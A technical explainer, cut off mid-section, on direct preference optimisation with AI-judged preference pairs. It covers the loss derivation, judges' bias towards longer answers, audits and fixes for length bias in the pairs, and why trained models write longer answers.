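# Preference optimisation with AI-labelled pairs: why it lengthens answers, and adding a supervised loss to control it

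## Preference pairs, AI labels and the DPO loss

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of chat models. The developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions and shows it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. Training then shifts the model towards answers like the marked ones. In openly published work, other language models now mark most of the pairs, because human annotators are slow and expensive. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simple and popular way to learn from such pairs. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the ten models then at the top of a public leaderboard for open models had been trained with DPO.

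Models tuned this way tend to write longer answers, often without a matching gain in quality. One remedy adds a second term to the DPO loss, the supervised loss that developers use to teach a model by example. Judging this remedy requires some familiarity with the DPO loss, which has only a few parts.

### Teaching by example and teaching by comparison

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these, which is an absurdly small number, so people work with its logarithm, a sum over tokens:

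$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers by making them more probable. Its loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Preference training generally needs SFT first. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that applying DPO directly to a base model, without SFT, produced a model that performed terribly.

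Imitation can also stop improving a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, found that more fine-tuning on the reasoning of a strong outside model made the Olmo model worse. Pairing the same texts with much poorer ones from a small model and training on the contrast made it better.

Such a contrast is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Pairs are also practical, because judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing an expert one.

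### The Bradley-Terry model and the penalised objective

To learn from comparisons, one needs a theory of how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

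When two answers' scores differ by 0, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. The model also implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Real preferences break this rule, for instance when different attributes decide different comparisons (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*), but most methods use Bradley-Terry anyway.

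The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn a high reward from it. Left alone, that training would drift towards strange texts that the reward model happens to score highly, so the objective has a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

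The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, taken over answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

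### Deriving the DPO loss

The insight of Rafailov and colleagues was that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward answers, more sharply when $\beta$ is small. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is hard to use directly because computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible in practice.

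But it can run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, and both answers share the prompt $x$, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models and nothing else. Replace the ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its parameters to make the observed marks as likely as possible. That is the DPO loss:

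$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the bracket is an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and DPO trains the model as a classifier to make this margin positive. Training uses ordinary gradient descent on a table of pairs.

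### One pair, with numbers

Take a single pair with invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −100 |
| Log-probability, model in training | −112 | −104 |
| Log-ratio | +8 | −4 |
| Implicit reward | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. The model's implied probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(1.2), about 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, about 0.26. Before the first training step, both log-ratios were zero, so the margin was zero and the loss was log 2, about 0.69.

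Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β·σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, and would be 0.23 at a margin of 1.2 and 0.77 at a margin of −1.2. Pairs in the wrong order therefore get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

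In the same example, halving $\beta$ to 0.05 lowers the margin to 0.6 and raises the loss to 0.44. The pair's gradient becomes larger relative to $\beta$. To restore the margin to 1.2, the gap between the log-ratios would have to widen from 12 to 24. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference model before the loss falls to a given level.

In the example, the model in training still gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one (log-probabilities of −104 and −112). The loss still counts the pair as correctly ordered because it measures change from the reference model, not absolute probability. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If the chosen answer had fallen to −125 and the rejected one to −117, the log-ratios would be −5 and −17, and the margin would again be 1.2. The loss would be the same, although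 the model had become *less* likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer. A supervised loss on the chosen answer would rise as that probability fell.

### How models came to do the labelling

The derivation is the same whether a person or a model labels the pairs. The first systems used human labels, and RLHF typically needed tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the human labels used at the AI company Anthropic with AI labels. Their model wrote two answers to a prompt designed to elicit harmful behaviour, and a language model then answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fitted a written principle. About ten such principles replaced all the human labels on harmlessness, while labels on helpfulness still came from people. Part of the appeal was speed, because the developers could change the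 objective without collecting new human labels.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Human evaluators preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of its SFT starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

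Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) then scaled up AI labelling in *UltraFeedback*. They collected about 64,000 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the roughly 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They argued that money, time and annotators' knowledge would always limit human preference data.

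Tunstall and colleagues used this dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B, with DPO. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen answer and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs and required no human annotation. Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama2-Chat, a model ten times its size trained on a large amount of human feedback. However, GPT-4 produced the training labels and also scores MT-Bench, so any bias in its scoring would affect both.

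These systems are history now, and the practice is routine in prominent open recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024) used GPT-4o as its judge in building a mix of more than 270,000 pairs for its smallest model; *Olmo 3* in 2025 combined GPT-judged pairs with pairs that set a large model's answer against a small model's; and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) took a judge-ranked preference set as the starting point for its experiments. (In the large-against-small pairs no judge reads anything. The size of the model that wrote the answer stands in for quality.)

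### Fixed pairs and fresh ones

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues described it, learns from pairs that the developer collects and labels beforehand, and these stay the same while the model changes. Ideally the answers come from the SFT model, but in practice people reuse public datasets of other models' answers, as Tunstall and colleagues did. *Tulu 3* included some pairs in which one answer came from its own SFT model, and average benchmark results improved. Its dataset was still fixed once training began.

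The alternative is to have the model write new answers during training and to label those. Reinforcement learning works this way, and iterative DPO alternates between generating new pairs and training on them. Lee and colleagues describe how a reward model used to judge the new answers becomes less reliable as the language model's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. They avoided this by having a language model score each new answer directly.

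How much this matters depends on how well the fixed pairs cover what the model might write. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that methods like DPO need data covering the answers of every model that training could produce, while online reinforcement learning only needs data covering the answers of the best one. No real dataset comes close to meeting the requirement for DPO. If a model trained on fixed pairs starts to write answers much longer than any in the data, the dataset has no labels that penalise them.

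### A label is a stand-in for quality

In the terms of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), AI labelling replaces the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that a model would. How closely the two match matters, as do the effects of any mismatch. Human preference is also only a rough guide to whether an answer is correct and useful, so the training signal is two steps removed from quality. DPO will train the model towards any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, even if that feature is unrelated to correctness.

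A model can usually make its answers longer more easily than it can make them more accurate, which requires knowledge it may lack. If judges prefer longer answers even slightly (verbosity bias), training on their choices partly teaches the model to write more. The increase in length can be disproportionate to the difference in the training data. Park and colleagues trained on human-labelled dialogues in which chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, and the resulting models' answers were, on average, about twice as long. Length exploitation is a rise in measured preference that comes from writing more, without a matching rise in quality.

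The usual measure, the win rate, does a poor job of catching it. A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which an annotator or judge prefers one model's answer to another's, with 50% meaning parity. If the judge favours longer answers, a wordier model wins more often. A length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

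Correcting for length can change how good a set of labels appears. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels based on the size of the model that wrote each answer with labels based on GPT-4o's judgement. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for length. According to the paper, the model had probably learned GPT-4o's preference for longer answers. However, length does not fully explain the gains from training on feedback. Both feedback-trained models tested by Lee and colleagues wrote longer answers than the SFT model, and both still beat it after an adjustment for length.

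## Labelling pairs with a model and checking them for length bias

To make AI-labelled pairs, developers first sample a few answers to each prompt. A judge or reward model compares the answers, often in both orders. A script then uses the results to label answers as chosen or rejected, and drops pairs that were too close to call. Each of these steps can introduce a preference for longer answers, including the steps developers added to make the labels cleaner.

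### From sampled answers to pairs

The answers in a pair may come from one model or from two. One model's answers to the same prompt differ in length only by chance, but different models tend to write answers of different lengths. *Olmo 3* reports that larger models write longer answers, so pairs that match a large model with a small one are biased towards length before they are judged. In the weak-model pairs of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, however, the rejected answers were generally longer, perhaps because small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the generation limit.

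A language model can then judge each pair. Its prompt typically contains the question and both answers, and asks for an explanation and a verdict (A, B or tie). *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of one GPT-4 comparison at about $0.05, a fifteenth of an earlier estimate for a human comparison. A reward model instead gives each answer a numerical score. It is trained on earlier labels, so if those favoured longer answers, its scores probably do too.

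Judges can also favour an answer because it comes first or second. The usual fix is to ask twice with the answers swapped and count a contradiction as a tie. This doesn't correct length bias, because a judge biased towards long answers picks the longer one in both orders, and its consistency makes the pair look reliable. Swapping might even concentrate the problem, since the surviving pairs are those where the judge picked the same answer both times, and a big difference in length can cause this.

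With more than two answers per prompt, someone has to decide which ones to pair. A common choice is the best and the worst, which gives the clearest contrast but also magnifies any link between score and length. Suppose that, among the answers to one prompt, scores and lengths are roughly normal with a correlation of $\rho$, and lengths have a standard deviation of $s$. Then

$$\text{expected length gap} \approx \rho \, s \, d_K$$

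where $d_K$ is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.13 for two draws, 2.06 for four and 3.53 for sixteen. With an invented correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 400 characters, the chosen answer comes out about 135 characters longer with two samples and 424 longer with sixteen. The scorer is no more biased in the second case. It just has more answers to choose from.

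Real gaps can be bigger than that. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a DPO-trained model, scored them with the model's own implicit reward, and paired the best with the worst. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

The last step is to drop near-ties, but this can keep pairs whose score gap comes only from length bias. If two answers are equally good and one is padded, an unbiased scorer gives them nearly the same score, and the filter removes the pair. A scorer that favours length scores the padded answer clearly higher, so the filter keeps the pair.

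A separate reward model can catch some bad labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran one over five open DPO datasets, and in four of them it agreed with the marked preference in only 70–80% of pairs. But two models biased towards long answers will both pick the longer one, so this check is better at finding random errors than shared ones.

Even a modest lean in the pairs can matter a great deal. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimises the DPO loss exactly, assuming that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

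$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. If an answer is 10% more common among chosen than among rejected answers, its probability rises by a factor of about 2.6 relative to that of an answer equally common in both. Training stops well short of this exact solution but moves the model towards it, whether the answer was more common among the chosen because it was good or because it was long.

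### What judges do with longer answers

Saito and colleagues first checked whether GPT-4 prefers longer answers. They took three creative-writing prompts, one of them for a travel blog post about Hawaii, sampled 100 answers to each from Vicuna-7B (an open chat model), and had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. This result alone doesn't establish a length bias, because Vicuna's longer blog posts may have been better, as the paper points out.

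So they turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of conversations with an assistant, and looked at how often GPT-4 agreed with the people. Where people had preferred the longer text, GPT-4 mostly did too. Where people had preferred the shorter one, GPT-4 often went for the longer one anyway. The bias score is the difference between two error rates, with the human label counting as correct:

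$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{human chose longer})$$

A judge that errs equally often whether people preferred the longer or the shorter text scores 0, and one that always picks the longer text scores 1. GPT-4 scored 0.328, meaning its error rate was about 33 percentage points higher when people had preferred the shorter text. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. People in this dataset tended to favour longer texts, so the score compares the judge with human taste, not with quality. It also treats a five-word difference in length like a 500-word one, so the paper recommends plotting agreement against the length difference as well.

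Earlier tests reviewed by Saito and colleagues had found less length bias in GPT-4. When researchers padded lists by repeating items, the padding fooled GPT-4 less than 10% of the time, but it fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model more than 90% of the time. Repeated list items are easier to spot than ordinary wordiness, though. In summarisation, another group found that GPT-4 preferred *short* texts, mainly when it graded them one at a time. So whether a model favours long or short texts can depend on the task and on how it is asked to judge them.

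*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) avoided relying on human taste by constructing pairs with a known correct verdict. For 50 questions, a model wrote a base answer, averaging 64 words, and then an expanded version, averaging 178 words. It was told to elaborate without adding new facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. In another 25 pairs, the judge compared a complete answer, averaging 485 words, with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, and the correct verdict was the longer answer.

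| Judge | Padded pairs: plain prompt | Padded pairs: step-by-step reasoning | Padded pairs: rubric, reasoning and swapped order | Truncated pairs: complete answer preferred (plain prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
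| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

A score of +0.44 means that the longer answer won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one. For GPT-4o the difference was two pairs, which is negligible. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was six pairs in favour of the shorter answer, which could easily be chance, depending on how many of the other verdicts were ties. The preference for longer answers in Llama and Gemini Pro is much harder to attribute to chance.

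On their own, the truncated pairs can't be used to distinguish a preference for complete answers from a preference for long ones, because a judge that looked only at length would also pick the complete answer every time. Soumik acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper, but the abstract cites these pairs as evidence that the preferences on padded pairs can't be an effect of length alone. The truncated pairs do rule out a judge that fails to notice missing content, or one that prefers the shorter answer even when content is missing. Together, the two sets are most informative about GPT-4o and Claude, which didn't favour padded answers but did favour complete ones.

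There is a flaw in the padded pairs too. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, which is right, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer isn't the padded one, so the score mixes a taste for padding with something else. (One list of claims in the paper still has every judge preferring conciseness. The table of results contradicts it, and the table is the thing to go by.)

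A labelling prompt can make a judge agree with people more and also favour longer answers more. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its verbosity bias from neutral to +0.26. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, the biggest improvement on that benchmark, but also changed its slight preference for the shorter answer into a slight preference for the longer one. None of the strategies reduced verbosity bias across all the judges.

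Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) to plain prose when the content was the same, by +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators, on 30 of the pairs, preferred it only 57% of the time. If longer answers also carry more formatting, some of the judges' apparent preference for length will be a preference for formatting. Soumik ran these judges between April and June 2025, so the scores are a reason to test the judge one actually uses rather than a guide to choosing one.

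### An audit of the pairs

Developers can check their own pairs without a new benchmark by measuring how often the chosen answer is longer and the mean length gap (chosen minus rejected). They can then compare both figures with those from people who label a random subsample without seeing the judge's marks. The median gap also helps, because a few extremely long answers can greatly shift the mean. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that chosen answers in the Tülu 3 preference data average 443.9 tokens and rejected ones 441.3. Averages this close could come from balanced pairs, or from many slightly longer chosen answers and a few enormous rejected ones.

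Here is the audit on 1,000 invented pairs. The judge chose the longer answer in 640 of them, or 64%, and the chosen answers were on average 35 tokens longer. People then labelled 200 of the pairs, drawn at random:

| | Judge chose longer | Judge chose shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose longer | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Human chose shorter | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

On these 200 pairs, the mean gap is 34 tokens with the judge's labels and 22 with the human ones.

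An unbiased judge can choose the longer answer more than half the time, because a longer answer is sometimes better: it may contain a step or an example that the user needed and the shorter one lacks. In this sample, the judge chose the longer answer 64% of the time and people chose it 58% of the time. Of the 14 points by which the judge exceeds 50%, 8 also appear in the human labels, which leaves an excess of 6 points.

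Even the 6-point excess is uncertain. It comes entirely from the disagreements, 30 in one direction and 18 in the other, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +13 points. With 800 human labels in the same proportions, the interval would run from about +3 to +9. Two hundred labels are enough to detect a large bias in the judge, but too few to detect a mild one.

The bias score of Saito and colleagues would be 30/84 − 18/116 on this table, or about 0.20. If the 48 disagreements had split evenly, 24 each way, the judge and people would have chosen the longer answer equally often, but the score would still be 24/84 − 24/116, or about 0.08. The score is positive whenever the judge and people choose the longer answer equally often, do so in more than half of the pairs, and sometimes disagree. This may account for part of GPT-4's score of 0.328. The plain difference between the judge's share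 of longer choices and people's share doesn't have this problem.

The subsample should come from the final pairs, after all selection and filtering, not from the raw pool of answers. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show how a judge that matches human preferences on a reference sample can become biased again when someone selects which pairs to use. The judge's errors cancel out on the reference sample, but selection changes the mix so that they no longer do. For instance, a judge that overrates long advice and underrates long code may look fine overall until a filter removes most of the code. The paper analyses the case where a developer picks pairs for labelling, but pairing the best answer with the worst also changes the mix, so the same warning should apply. Computing the figures separately for each kind of prompt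 also helps, because the relation between length and GPT-4's preference had a different shape for each of the three creative-writing prompts.

The human labels are imperfect too, because people may also overrate long answers. Pairs in which one answer is objectively correct avoid this problem. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test seven fairly small judges. When another model rewrote the wrong answers to appeal to various biases, the judges' average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in mathematics, where the judges had originally done best. A similar test for length would pad the wrong answers and leave the right ones unchanged. It would work only for questions with a right answer, and most chat prompts don't have one.

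### Repairing the pairs

If the audit finds an excess, the simplest fix is to discard pairs with a large length gap. *Olmo 3* does this for some of its data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyses the same pipeline, lists its DPO data as 125,000 large-against-small pairs, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The Olmo developers found that chosen answers tended to be longer in both main sources, and limited the difference between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn subsets. Such a limit isn't a standard part of curation. For UltraMix, a selection from their five datasets, Djuhera and colleagues list prompt quality, task category and the reward model's assessment as criteria, but not length.

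A cap limits the size of the length gap but not its direction, so every pair can pass even if the chosen answer is always 50 tokens longer. Matching is stricter because, for each pair in which the chosen answer is longer, it keeps one in which the chosen answer is shorter by about the same amount. It also discards some pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, cites earlier experiments in which balancing the preferences or truncating the lengths helped in some cases and not in others.

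Pan and colleagues found that, with the chosen answers fixed, the quality of the rejected ones made little difference to the trained model. An easier way to match lengths may therefore be to pair the best answer with whichever clearly worse answer is closest to it in length, instead of with the worst one.

Chen and colleagues changed the scoring instead. Their method, DICE, repeatedly trains a model on pairs that it has generated and scored itself, so a lean in one round feeds into the next. They subtracted a length penalty from the implicit reward before picking the best and worst answers:

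$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, $|y|$ is the length in characters, and α is the value that brings the lengths of chosen and rejected answers closest together. Finding α requires re-ranking the sampled answers but no training runs. At α = 0.023, the mean length gap fell from 1,031 characters to 21.

Training then gave these results for a model that started from Zephyr-7B, with win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

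| Length penalty when picking pairs | Average answer (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| α = 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| α = 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The penalty shortened the answers by 18% and improved both win rates. Doubling it sharply lowered the raw win rate, presumably because the model now learned from the pairs to answer too briefly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports that when half of the training pairs came from UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.9% to 19.0% but lowered the raw one from 19.1% to 17.7%. These results come from one starting model, and the developers also tuned β on AlpacaEval 2, so the absolute figures probably overstate how well the method works. The comparison between penalties is more reliable, and it gives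 reasonable support for equal lengths as a target.

But equal lengths may be the wrong target. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no correct length. A request for information about a tennis player could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on why the user wants it. The paper's method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), adds a word limit to the prompt and relabels the pair according to that limit.

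Suppose the chosen answer has 150 words and the rejected one 90. LIFT makes two new pairs, each with a length limit. The first limit is 160 words, which both answers meet, so the labels stay the same. The second is drawn at random between 90 and 150 words, say 120. The 150-word answer exceeds it, so the 90-word answer becomes the chosen one. If the originally chosen answer is the shorter one, it stays chosen in both new pairs. LIFT leaves out pairs whose answers differ by fewer than ten words, and training uses both the original and new pairs.

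This shifts the balance a lot. Take 100 pairs, with the longer answer chosen in 60. LIFT turns them into 200 pairs with limits, and the longer answer is the chosen one in only 60 of those. (The paper's own counts contain a slip. It started from 3,200 pairs with human rankings and reports 1,894 with a longer chosen answer and 1,083 with a shorter one, but then counts 1,083 reversals, where its rule would give 1,894.)

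GPT-4 Turbo went over the limit on almost half of the prompts that set a word limit. LIFT-trained models broke the limits less often than existing models and had better win rates. *LARFT* (2026) still calls precise length control a persistent challenge, and tackles it with reinforcement learning that also trains the model to recognise how long its own answers are.

However, LIFT has a gap for anyone whose users don't state a length limit. The only training pairs without a limit in the prompt are the original ones, which stay in the data unchanged. If the longer answer was chosen in 60% of those pairs before, it is still chosen in 60% of them.

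## Why the trained model writes longer answers

Research on DPO offers three explanations for the extra length. The labels may favour longer answers, even if only slightly. The loss sums log-ratios over tokens, so length affects it directly. The pairs also cover only a tiny part of what the model can write, so training does little to control its other outputs. All three can apply in the same run, but rebalancing the pairs mainly addresses the first.

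### How much longer, and how soon

Park and colleagues measured plain DPO's effect on length most closely. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). In HH, chosen answers were only about four tokens longer than rejected ones. In TL;DR, chosen answers averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. On both datasets, the trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything in the training pairs. They tested β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers.

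In a run on HH with β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at about the same point. After that, length and divergence from the reference model kept rising but the win rate did not. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly learned to produce longer answers, which raised the win rate, and then failed to learn the subtler things that make an answer better.

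People labelled both datasets, so AI labels can't be the only cause of lengthening, though an AI judge's bias towards longer answers adds to it.

With AI-labelled pairs and larger models, the increase is usually smaller. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained six models on UltraFeedback for one epoch at β = 0.1. These are the average answer lengths in tokens:

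| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, before | AlpacaEval 2, after DPO | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, SFT only | 220 | 266 | 170 | 191 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 326 | 368 |
| Llama3-8B, SFT only | 167 | 235 | 156 | 178 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 255 | 323 |
| Qwen2-7B, SFT only | 173 | 204 | 160 | 181 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 359 | 321 |

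On AlpacaEval 2, answers became 8% to 41% longer. On MT-Bench, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers became 11% shorter, although the paper says DPO consistently makes models more verbose.

The discrepancy between papers is bigger. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, also trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1, for three epochs. The model's average answer barely changed, going from 421 tokens to 422. They attribute this to the model's thorough earlier training, which had already included DPO. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues started from the same model and its answers became 21% longer. The two groups must also have sampled or counted answers differently, because Lu and colleagues report an average of 421 tokens before training and Liu and colleagues report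 326. For another model, Tulu2-13B, Lu and colleagues report a rise from 262 tokens to 372.

### A small lean in the labels, multiplied

Raheja and Pochhi give the standard account, which attributes longer answers to a bias in the reward signal combined with too little regularisation. In the exact solution of the DPO loss given earlier, the ratio between chosen and rejected answers is raised to the power 1/β, which greatly amplifies a small gap. This could explain how a gap of only four tokens doubles the length of an answer.

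We can roughly estimate the effect for HH by assuming that chosen and rejected answers differ only in length, and that every answer has a fixed chance of stopping after each token: 1 in 79.6 for chosen answers and 1 in 75.7 for rejected ones, to match their average lengths in tokens. This describes the data fairly well, since it implies median lengths of 55 and 52 tokens and the real medians are 57 and 51. After any given token, a chosen answer is then 0.066% more likely to continue than a rejected one. At β = 0.1, this ratio is raised to the tenth power, which increases the difference to 0.66%. If the reference model writes answers as long as the chosen ones, training lowers the chance of stopping from 1.26% per token to 0.61%, and the average answer grows from 80 tokens to 165.

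The result depends on the shape of the length distribution. If lengths instead follow bell curves with equal spread, the average simply moves by the gap divided by β:

$$\text{new average length} = \text{reference average} + \frac{\text{chosen average} - \text{rejected average}}{\beta}$$

| β | Average length, fixed chance of stopping | Average length, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 | 87 |
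| 0.1 | 165 | 119 |
| 0.05 | no limit | 158 |

The table shows that a four-token gap alone could account for most or all of the doubling, and for the effect of β. It isn't a forecast, because training stops short of the exact solution.

Two results from Lu and colleagues, who also trained Pythia-2.8B, give a partial check. On HH at β = 0.05, plain DPO produced answers averaging 250 tokens, with a cap of 256. That looks like the runaway case in the table, although they always took the most likely next token, which can make a small model repeat itself. On TL;DR at β = 0.5, the bell-curve formula predicts an average of about 43 tokens, and they measured 54. The increase over the dataset's chosen answers is about three times the predicted one, so other causes may have contributed, or the starting model may already have written long summaries.

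The labels could also explain how quickly answers lengthen. Before the first step, every pair has a margin of zero and therefore the same weight, so the gradient depends only on the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) cites a result by Moya and colleagues that, from the first gradient step, DPO learns any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers. Length is such a feature, and it is the same feature in every pair, whereas what makes an answer good varies from prompt to prompt.

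### A loss that sums over tokens

Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both argue that the DPO loss would be sensitive to length even without a lean in the labels. An answer's log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

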